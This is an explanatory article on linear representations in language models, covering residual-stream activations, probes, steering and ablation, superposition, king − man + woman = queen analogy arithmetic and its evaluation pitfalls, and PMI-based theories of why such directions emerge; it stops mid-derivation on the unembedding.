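# Linear representations of abstract concepts in language models

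## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A language model predicts how a text continues. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts, including gender, sentiment and truth, seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, a point further along the sentiment direction would correspond to a more positive text. Researchers call this a linear representation. When a concept is represented this way, simple arithmetic is enough to detect it inside the model or to strengthen or weaken it.

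### From text to activations

The program first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a German title of 12 words has 27 tokens. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To produce a longer text, the program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

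The model turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector's dimension is the length of that list. A two-dimensional vector can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. People used vectors to represent meaning before language models existed. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, trace the idea to 1957 work by Charles Osgood and colleagues, who scored words for pleasantness, emotional intensity and degree of control. The vector for "heartbreak" was (2.5, 5.7, 3.6).

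A token's embedding is the vector a model assigns to the token before considering context. The model looks it up in a table with one row for each item in the vocabulary, so "bank" starts with the same embedding in sentences about ponds and loans. The rest of the model has to use the context to distinguish the two meanings.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens (never from later ones), and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector for the token, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the residual stream is simply a sum:

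residual stream after layer *n* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *n*

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token, so a text of ten tokens produces 320 activations in a model with 32 layers. The vectors have thousands of dimensions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a 32-layer model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and Jurafsky and Martin give 126 layers and 16,384 dimensions for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

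After the last layer, the model converts the final activation vector into scores for possible next tokens. It has one vector for each token in the vocabulary and takes the dot product of each with the final activation, multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. This step, called the unembedding, gives one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, producing positive probabilities that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction for the next token comes from the activation at the last position, because only that position has access to the whole text.

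Researchers can also apply the unembedding to activations from an earlier layer to get a rough idea of what they contain. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a teaching tool that does this. In one example sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. An activation can thus carry much more than the identity of its own token.

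### Measuring along a direction

Unlike Osgood's three coordinates, the coordinates of a residual stream generally don't have names. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that connect it to the layers, and obtain a model with exactly the same behaviour. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent a concept. A concept direction may point anywhere in the space, and it usually combines many coordinates.

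The dot product can measure how far an activation lies along such a direction. It is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. Its size also grows with the lengths of the vectors (the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). Dividing the dot product by both lengths removes this effect and gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). Dividing only by the length of the concept direction gives the projection, which is how far the activation lies along that direction. If the concept direction already has length 1, the dot product equals the projection.

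An example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for positive sentiment in a tiny model. Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let a = (3, 1) be an activation from a favourable film review and b = (1, −2) one from an unfavourable review. Then:

- projection of a = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6
- projection of b = 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.0

The cosine similarities with v are 0.82 and −0.45. Neither coordinate is "the sentiment coordinate" here; the measurement needs both.

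In a real model nobody hands the researcher v. One common way to look for it is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses logistic regression for this purpose. With a constant term *c* included, the formula is

P(label is "positive") = σ(w · activation + c)

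where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the predictions fit. The language model itself does not change. If training happened to arrive at w = v and c = 0, the probe would give a a probability of 0.93 and b one of 0.27. For more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, in the form that Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write as Wh + b, with h for the activation. The learned weight vector is then a candidate for the concept direction.

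Much of the literature reports the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a projection or a probe separates two groups. The AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, if three favourable reviews have projections of 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3, and two unfavourable ones have 0.5 and −1.0, there are six pairs of a favourable and an unfavourable review. The favourable review scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off between "positive" and "negative", but for the same reason a high AUROC does not guarantee a good cut-off on new data.

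### Changing an activation

Computing a projection reads an activation without changing it. Researchers can also edit an activation at some layer and let the remaining layers run on the edited version. The table compares three such edits with reading alone, using the same v, a and b.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Projection on v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | a · v | 2.6 | 2.6 (a is unchanged) |
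| Adding | b + 2v = (1, −2) + (1.2, 1.6) | (2.2, −0.4) | 1.0 |
| Removing | a − 2.6v = (3, 1) − (1.56, 2.08) | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Swapping | a − 2.6v + (−1.0)v | (0.84, −1.88) | −1.0 |

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction, chosen by the researcher, to change the model's output. Adding 2v moves the unfavourable review from −1.0 to 1.0, and a larger multiple would move it further. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case from 2024, in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised the feature's strength, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

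Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a direction. We measure the component (2.6 for a) and subtract that much of v. The result is perpendicular to v, so a probe along v outputs zero for every activation. However, zero may not be a neutral amount of the concept. If a model's activations all had projections between 4 and 6, setting the projections to zero would produce activations well outside the range that later layers normally receive.

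Swapping is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a value from one input with the corresponding value from another. Basic activation patching replaces the entire activation. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The model first processes each text separately. It then processes the Colosseum text again, but with the activation at one layer and one position taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation contained enough information to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

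Replacing a whole activation carries over every difference between the two texts at that point. The edit in the table replaces only a's sentiment component with b's and leaves the perpendicular part, (1.44, −1.08), unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the component along v. Such edits help show what a direction stands for because they can test whether the rest of the model uses the information that a successful probe finds in an activation.

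### More directions than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model presumably deals with far more concepts than that. It can still give each concept its own direction if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, because the possible number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in size, which puts them within about one degree of a right angle. Superposition is the use of such overlapping directions to store more features than a space has dimensions. It causes interference, since an activation that contains one feature also has small projections on many others. Interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time, as the Golden Gate Bridge is from most texts.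 In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers are cautious about how much carries over from these toy networks with synthetic data to real models.

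### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in their activation spaces. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with popularising the term in machine learning. They searched Google Scholar and found 2 new papers that used the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

In the picture that Elhage and colleagues propose, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

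activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ measures how strongly that feature is present. The hypothesis requires only that the activation represent features linearly. Working out whether a review is sarcastic may still take many layers of nonlinear computation.

The claim is imprecise because it depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, would exclude properties that a model might use but nobody has thought of yet. The third, which they adopt as a working definition while admitting that it is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. The one-sentence version of the claim also leaves open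 whether it covers all concepts or only some, and whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the one that changes it. The following sections test the hypothesis, starting with the word embeddings that made it famous, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was supposed to give "queen".

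## How well does king − man + woman = queen work?

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson used this arithmetic in 1973, forty years before the famous equation. They modelled concepts as points in a space, and the relation between two concepts as the step from one point to the other. They obtained the points by multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. To solve "rat is to pig as goat is to ?", one starts at goat and takes the step that leads from rat to pig. The four points of a perfect analogy form a parallelogram, so this is called the parallelogram model. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to this work in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*.

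If gender is a direction, the step from "man" to "woman" should be roughly the same as the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "uncle" to "aunt".

### Solving analogies with word vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two simple networks that learn one vector per word, called an embedding, from very large amounts of text. One network predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The software became known as word2vec. Neither network is trained to solve analogies.

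The procedure for answering "a is to b as c is to ?" has three steps:

1. Compute b − a + c.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and the vector of every word in the vocabulary.
3. Leave out a, b and c, and return the word with the highest similarity.

If a, b and c are "man", "woman" and "king", the first step gives woman − man + king, which is the same as king − man + woman.

To measure how often this works, Mikolov and colleagues wrote the test now known as the Google analogy set. It has 8,869 semantic questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to ?", and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as "great is to greater as tough is to ?". The questions cover 14 relations. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. The best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 dimensions and 6 billion words of training text, got 65.6% right. Random guessing from a vocabulary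 of up to a million words would score almost zero.

The wrong answers are often close to the right ones. In a list of examples from a smaller model, Paris − France + Italy gives "Rome", but "big is to bigger as small is to ?" gives "larger". "Copper is to Cu as uranium is to ?" gives "plutonium", and "Japan is to sushi as the USA is to ?" gives "pizza".

### Leaving out the input words

Mikolov and colleagues mention the third step only in a parenthesis, but the method depends on it. Suppose that a tiny model has these vectors: king (4, 1, 1), man (0, 1, 0), woman (0, −0.2, 0) and queen (3, −1, 2). Then:

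- king − man + woman = (4, −0.2, 1)
- cosine similarity with king = 16.8 / (4.13 × 4.24) = 0.96
- cosine similarity with queen = 14.2 / (4.13 × 3.74) = 0.92

The word closest to king − man + woman is "king" itself, and "queen" ranks first only if "king" is excluded. Adding the step from "man" to "woman" does move the vector closer to "queen", from a starting similarity of 0.82. But that step has a length of 1.2, compared with 4.2 for the "king" vector, so the result stays close to "king".

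Real embeddings behave similarly. Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021), in *Abelian Neural Networks*, used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and found that accuracy on the Google set fell from 73.59% to 20.64% when they allowed the input words as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that with the input words allowed, the closest word was c (the "king" of the example) in 93% of cases and b in another 5%.

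Linzen argues that building the exclusion into the method as a rule of thumb makes a high score weaker evidence about the geometry of the space, though he accepts that no sensible person would answer "king". The exclusion also rules out some correct answers, as in Abe and colleagues' example "do is to did as split is to split".

The same rule lies behind some well-known examples of gender bias in embeddings. For "he is to doctor as she is to ?", the standard method returns "nurse", but *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) showed that it returns "doctor" without the exclusion. Since the standard method cannot return "doctor", the answer "nurse" is not evidence of bias. Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that embeddings contain human biases, which researchers can measure in other ways. They object that analogies leave too much to the person who chooses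 the questions and the answers to report. They describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues whose first version accidentally posed its questions backwards and still reported examples that seemed to confirm the expected prejudice. When Nissim and colleagues reran the questions from a later version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

### How much does the offset contribute?

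The step from a to b, usually called the offset, may still be useful despite the fall to 20.64%. In the toy example, it pointed roughly the right way but was too short. A better test is to keep the exclusion and count how many questions one can still answer without the offset. Linzen did this with simple baselines that leave out part of the analogy. The table shows his results for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and other web text, with "man is to woman as king is to ?" as the example.

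| Words used | Return the word closest to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | king − man + woman | 0.60 |
| Only b and c | king + woman | about 0.31 |
| Only c | king | about 0.24 |

Returning the nearest neighbour of "king" would achieve about 40% of the full method's accuracy. The full method beat the baselines on every relation, but sometimes only slightly. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of the singular noun was the correct answer 70% of the time. Moving in the wrong direction, from plural to singular, still gave the right plural 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly reflects how close words like "banana" and "bananas" are to each other.

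Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from state to city is the offset from city to state with the opposite sign, so the two are equally consistent. But accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For American cities and their states, it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, probably because many cities share one state, so their offsets cannot all be equal. For capitals of well-known countries, it fell from 0.90 to 0.53, although each country has only one capital. Across the 14 relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which again suggests that the test partly measures which words are neighbours.

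How much the offset contributes to accuracy also depends on the size of the context used to train the embeddings. Linzen compared contexts of two, five and ten words on either side. With two words, accuracy was lowest, at 0.53, but the two baselines reached only about 0.12 and 0.11. With ten words, accuracy was 0.58 and the baselines reached about 0.32 and 0.25. The two-word embeddings therefore provided the best evidence for consistent offsets.

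### Three similarities in one sum

Some algebra explains why neighbours matter so much. Mikolov's experiments scaled every word vector to length 1 first, a step that the toy example skips. For such vectors, the cosine similarity is just the dot product, and the dot product of a candidate d with b − a + c splits into three parts. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, used this to rewrite the procedure as a search for the word d with the highest value of

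cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

The length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The method favors words similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". Linzen's baselines amount to dropping one or two of these three similarities.

A sum has the drawback that one large term can drown out the others. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed a multiplicative rule:

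cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. For embeddings, which can have negative cosines, they first rescale the similarities to the range from 0 to 1. Their example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?", where the answer should be "Iraq":

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Sum | Multiplicative score |
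|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

The additive rule picks Mosul, another Iraqi city, because similarity to Baghdad dominates the sum. The multiplicative rule depends only on ratios. It picks Iraq because Iraq is about 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is, which outweighs Mosul's smaller advantages on the other two terms.

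On the Google set, the multiplicative rule raised the accuracy of word2vec embeddings from 62.70% to 66.72%. It helped the vectors behind the table much more, raising their accuracy from 45.05% to 68.24%, slightly above word2vec. These vectors are built from Wikipedia counts rather than by a neural network, and each coordinate measures how strongly a word is associated with a particular neighbour in a given position. The regularities therefore do not require neural training, which suggests that they come from the statistics of text (the next section covers the mathematical explanation). The multiplicative rule also depends less, though still heavily, on excluding the input words from the possible answers. When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words, its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.47, while that of the additive rule fell from 0.74 to 0.21.

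Levy and Goldberg tried a third rule, which comes closest to the idea of a concept direction. It chooses the word d for which the step from c to d points in the same direction as the step from a to b, regardless of length. On the Google set this rule scored only 14.51%. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to ?", it is likely to find something feminine but not necessarily something royal. On a different test, which supplies a list of related word pairs to be ranked by how well they fit a relation, it scored 44.77%, against 38.49% for the additive rule. The direction of the step therefore carries information about the relation, but not enough to pick one word out of a vocabulary of nearly 190,000.

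### Which relations hold up?

The average score on the Google set hides large differences between relations and gives a lot of weight to geography, since 5,030 of the 8,869 semantic questions are about countries and capitals. With the multiplicative rule and word2vec embeddings, Levy and Goldberg reported 91% accuracy for the capitals of well-known countries, 89% for nationality adjectives (Switzerland, Swiss), 86% for comparatives and 76% for gender pairs in the family category. Accuracy was only 37% for opposites such as "ethical" and "unethical", 24% for adverbs and 15% for currencies.

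In 2016, Gladkova and colleagues designed a broader and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It covers 40 relations of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation. GloVe, another widely used set of word embeddings from 2014, did far worse on BATS than on earlier tests. Lee and colleagues contrast the 75% that GloVe's developers reported on analogy questions with less than 30% on BATS. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, cite a drop from 80.4% on the Google set to 28.5% on BATS.

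Drozd and colleagues also examined whether the embeddings lacked the information or the arithmetic failed to find it. The offset between a single pair of words can reflect differences unrelated to the relation being tested. For example, Queen is also a rock band, so "queen" occurs in many contexts where "king" does not. One remedy is to average the offsets of many pairs. Another is to combine a candidate's similarity to c with a classifier's estimate of whether the candidate belongs to the right class of words, such as capitals. The classifier uses logistic regression, so it is a linear probe on word embeddings. The table shows the results for GloVe on BATS.

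| Type of relation | Example | One pair | Average offset | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | follow : followed | 59.9% | 68.8% | 74.6% |
| World knowledge | Athens : Greece | 31.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Word meaning | sofa : couch | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Word formation | argue : argument | 10.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |

For skip-gram embeddings, the classifier helped much more with word formation, raising accuracy from 11.2% with one pair to 45.6%, so the embeddings contained much information that simple arithmetic had missed. Relations of meaning, such as synonyms and part–whole pairs, stayed below 20% with every method. Drozd and colleagues suggest that the classifier can learn little from these pairs. Words with the suffix "-ness" form a recognisable class, whereas the second words of synonym pairs have nothing in common.

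After these controls, the evidence for the offset is strongest for regular changes of word form. Linzen's baselines did poorly on superlatives, so their accuracy must come largely from the offset. Verb forms also score well on both test sets. Plurals do too, but largely because singular and plural are neighbours. The evidence for capitals is intermediate. Their accuracy is high, but it drops on reversal, and the sum of b and c accounts for much of it in the embeddings with ten-word contexts. Currencies, synonyms and most part–whole relations fail even without the controls.

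Later work on language models has found a similar division. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, a 2024 study of Llama 2 found linear representations for gender, country–capital pairs, plurals and other changes of word form, but not for part–whole relations. A 2025 study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B found them for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive.

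### People, language models and the parallelogram

The parallelogram began as a theory of human thinking, but it has problems there too. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths compared it with people's answers to a large set of analogies. It predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but across all answers, the simpler rule of choosing a word similar to c, the third word of the analogy, did better.

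Liu and colleagues suspected that the problem might be the answers rather than the theory, since people may recognise a good analogy without being able to produce one. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and each model answered every problem 40 times (203,040 responses in total). Then 390 people rated 4,048 completed analogies, using answers from both people and models, on how similar the relation between the last two words was to the relation between the first two, from 1 to 7.

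Raters slightly preferred the models' answers to people's. The largest average advantage was 0.18 points, for GPT-5-mini, and one of the six models, Qwen3-32B, had no significant advantage. People scored lower mainly because they gave many uncommon, weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was significantly better than people overall.

To find out what made an answer good, the researchers measured how well it fitted the parallelogram in GloVe's space, using the cosine similarity between the two offsets. The models' advantage in the ratings grew as their answers fitted better relative to people's answers to the same problem (a standardised coefficient of 0.205, where 0 means no relationship). Similarity to c had a small negative coefficient, −0.097. Less common words also earned higher ratings, but this did not explain the parallelogram's effect.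 The effect persisted among the most common answers, where models and people did equally well on average.

This is evidence that the parallelogram captures part of what people value in an analogy, but it still predicts poorly which answer someone will give. Similarity to c again predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did, for both people and models. The parallelogram's first choice matched only 4.8% of human responses and 6.3% of the models'.

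Liu and colleagues then trained a transformation of GloVe's space on 123,454 other analogies to make the parallelograms more exact. The matches rose to 9.8% and 13.0%, and the correlation between an answer's fit and its rating rose from 0.16 to 0.24. This gain shows that a space with more exact parallelograms models analogies better, but not that ordinary training produces such a space. A correlation of 0.24 also leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

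The language models' good answers also do not seem to come from parallelograms in their own activations. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on residual-stream activations from the four open-weight models, at every fourth layer. In GloVe's space, an answer's fit to the parallelogram predicted its rating with a coefficient of 0.193. The coefficients were between 0.033 and 0.094 with the models' activations for single words, and lower with activations for the same words inside the full analogy.

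## Why would learning from text produce such directions?

Word2vec is trained on running text, not on analogies, and Levy and Goldberg's vectors of plain neighbour counts solved analogies about as well as word2vec's vectors did. The standard explanation therefore starts with how often words occur near each other. The next steps are to work out what the dot product of two word vectors measures, then what the difference between two vectors measures, and from this, when four words form a parallelogram.

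### From counts to dot products

The skip-gram network learns two vectors for every word, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour, or context, of other words. People usually keep only w after training. In the common variant, negative sampling, the program takes each pair of neighbouring words from the text and adds k fake pairs, replacing the neighbour with a randomly drawn word. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to make these estimates as accurate as possible.

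Suppose that k is 1, that "king" and "crown" form 200 real pairs in the text, and that the random draws produce 10 fake ones. The best estimate that such a pair is real is then 200/210. The sigmoid gives this value when w · c = log(200/10), or about 3.0. In general, the best dot product is the logarithm of the number of real pairs divided by the number of fake ones. The number of fake pairs depends only on k and on how common the two words are. From this, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, also from 2014, derived the formula

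w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. A PMI of 0 means they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and the 3.0 for "king" and "crown" means 20 times as often. These values can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Word2vec approximates this table (shifted by log k) with dot products between the rows of two much smaller tables, which is called factorising the table.

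The formula holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg's table had 189,533 rows and the same number of columns. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 7%, and vectors with 100 dimensions by up to 39%. Training also fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, because frequent pairs count for more in the objective. Levy and Goldberg suspect that this helps word2vec with grammatical analogies, which depend on very common neighbours such as "the" and "had".

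The fit looks looser when one compares the vectors themselves. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They compared each word's vector with the one predicted by a linear projection of the PMI table, and the correlation averaged 0.64 for the 10,000 most common words. The factorisation is a useful approximation, but it leaves out part of what word2vec learns.

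### From dot products to parallelograms

PMI can also be written as log [P(c | w) / P(c)], where P(c | w) is the probability that a neighbour of w is c. When we subtract one word vector from another, P(c) and log k both cancel:

(king − man) · c = log [P(c | king) / P(c | man)]

The vector from "man" to "king" therefore encodes, for every context word, how much more likely that word is to appear near "king" than near "man". The table gives invented counts per 100,000 neighbouring words.

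| Context word | man | king | king / man | woman | queen | queen / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crown | 2 | 40 | 20 | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| river | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |
| guitar | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 24 | 3 |

The steps from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" both have a dot product of log 20, or 3.0, with the context vector for "crown", and −0.7 with the one for "river". If the ratios agreed for every context word, the two steps would have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two steps must be equal. Then king − man = queen − woman, which rearranges to king − man + woman = queen. The raw counts can still differ, as they do in the table, where "crown" is more common near "queen" than near "king".

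"Guitar" doesn't fit the pattern because it appears in text about the rock band Queen. The two steps therefore have different dot products with the context vector for "guitar", −0.7 and 1.1. A few such words distort the parallelogram slightly, but many would destroy it.

This derivation turns a question about vectors into one about text. It does not explain why the ratios should agree in the first place.

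### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, looked for the answer in paraphrases. In their sense, two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to occur around them. They interpret "man is to king as woman is to queen" as implying that {king, woman} paraphrases {queen, man}. Where "king" and "woman" occur close together, the other words nearby should be the same as where "queen" and "man" do. For each context word c, they then write out how far the parallelogram is off:

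PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is log [P(c | queen, man) / P(c | king, woman)]. It is zero if the word c is equally likely to appear near either pair.

The dependence error arises because adding two PMI values treats the two words as independent, when in fact "king" and "woman" may attract or avoid each other. To measure this for one pair, Allen and Hospedales compare the words' dependence near c with their dependence in general:

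D(king, woman) = log [P(king, woman | c) / (P(king | c) × P(woman | c))] − log [P(king, woman) / (P(king) × P(woman))]

The dependence error is D(king, woman) − D(queen, man). The two terms cancel if king and woman depend on each other in the same way as queen and man. The parallelogram therefore fails when the pairs have different neighbours or when their words depend on each other differently, unless the two errors offset each other.

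The equation is an identity, so it holds for any four words. The explanation also requires the paraphrase error to be small for real analogies, and Fournier and Dunbar found evidence against this. They used the word pairs of the BATS analogy test and counted two words as occurring together if both fell within a window of five words. Only 16% of the necessary pairs, such as "king" and "woman", ever did. The error was undefined for the rest, yet embeddings trained on the same text with the same window solved BATS analogies about as well as usual. Where the error was defined, typically millions of the 100 million candidate pairs of common words paraphrased a pair such as {king, woman} better than {queen, man} did.

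Allen and Hospedales assume a text large enough for all the relevant words to occur together. This text was small but still produced the regularities, so explaining them should not require a larger one.

### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a model in which a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, with the values +1 and −1. The model does not require "king" and "woman" to occur together. Each attribute independently influences which words occur together. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Two words with the same value then occur together 1 + s times as often as they would by chance, and two words with different values 1 − s times as often, where s is the strength of the attribute, between 0 and 1. With several attributes,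 the factors multiply.

Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance predicts. "King" and "woman" share neither, so they occur together 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often as chance predicts.

The ratios must now be equal. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, so the factor for gender cancels when we divide. Any royal context word is 1.6/0.4 = 4 times as likely near "king" as near "man", and 4 times as likely near "queen" as near "woman".

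The logarithm in PMI turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Apart from a constant that is the same for every pair of words, each term is

γ × (value for the first word) × (value for the second word), with γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

Here γ is 0.69 for royalty and 0.20 for gender. A sum of products is exactly what a dot product computes. A word's vector can therefore simply list its attributes, each multiplied by the square root of γ:

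- man = (−0.83, −0.45)
- woman = (−0.83, 0.45)
- king = (0.83, −0.45)
- queen = (0.83, 0.45)

King − man + woman equals (0.83, 0.45), the vector for "queen". Each attribute has its own direction, and the arithmetic is exact at any strengths.

### Four observations about embeddings

Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to explain four earlier observations. Three concern embeddings built from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. An embedding with K dimensions uses the K eigenvectors that account for the most of the table.

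The first observation is that the strongest patterns separate words by meaning. In the model, these patterns correspond to the attributes, except for one that is the same for all words. The second observation is that analogies become more accurate as K grows and then stop improving. In the model, this happens because each added pattern supplies another attribute until all of them are included. For example, an embedding that included royalty but not gender would give "king" and "queen" the same vector.

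Third, analogies work better if one takes the logarithm of the table first. The raw table also contains patterns for products of attributes. In the pattern for royal × female, "man" and "queen" have the value +1, and "woman" and "king" have −1. King − man + woman therefore gives −3 on this pattern, while "queen" is at +1. The pattern has a strength of only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so it enters the embedding after both attributes. If the strengths vary widely, however, the product of two strong attributes can enter before a weak attribute and make the arithmetic less accurate. Taking the logarithm removes the product patterns. In tests on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithm of the table did better on analogies than the raw table and stayed accurate at high dimensions.

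*Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) reports that gender analogies still work even when the training text has no sentences containing both words of a pair such as king–queen, man–woman or actor–actress. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the regularity does not come mainly from such words appearing together.

The attribute model explains why. Gender affects how often "queen" occurs with every other word in the vocabulary, not just "king". With 8 attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table. Pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of those cells, or 0.4%, and the share shrinks as the number of attributes grows. Setting these cells to zero therefore hardly changes the strongest patterns. When Korchinski and colleagues zeroed the matching cells in the Wikipedia table, one relation at a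 time, accuracy fell only slightly.

The model starts with a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. But in a version with 12 attributes, analogies still worked very well after the researchers deleted 85% of the words at random and added noise to the table. The model also fits the data better than a 2016 theory by Arora and colleagues, which assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. An even spread would make the main patterns equally strong, but in Wikipedia text their strengths vary widely.

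Still, the result depends mostly on the assumption that attributes act independently, since the agreement of the ratios follows directly from it. Real words are more complicated than this. Korchinski and colleagues mention words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. The model does plausibly explain why synonyms do so badly on analogy tests, since no single attribute separates the two words in every pair.

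### From word pairs to next-token prediction

A language model is not trained to reproduce a table of word pairs, but its last step, the unembedding, has a similar form. Let h be the final activation and u a token's unembedding vector. When we compare two tokens, the softmax denominator cancels:

h · (u_queen − u_king) = log [P(queen | text) / P(king | text)]

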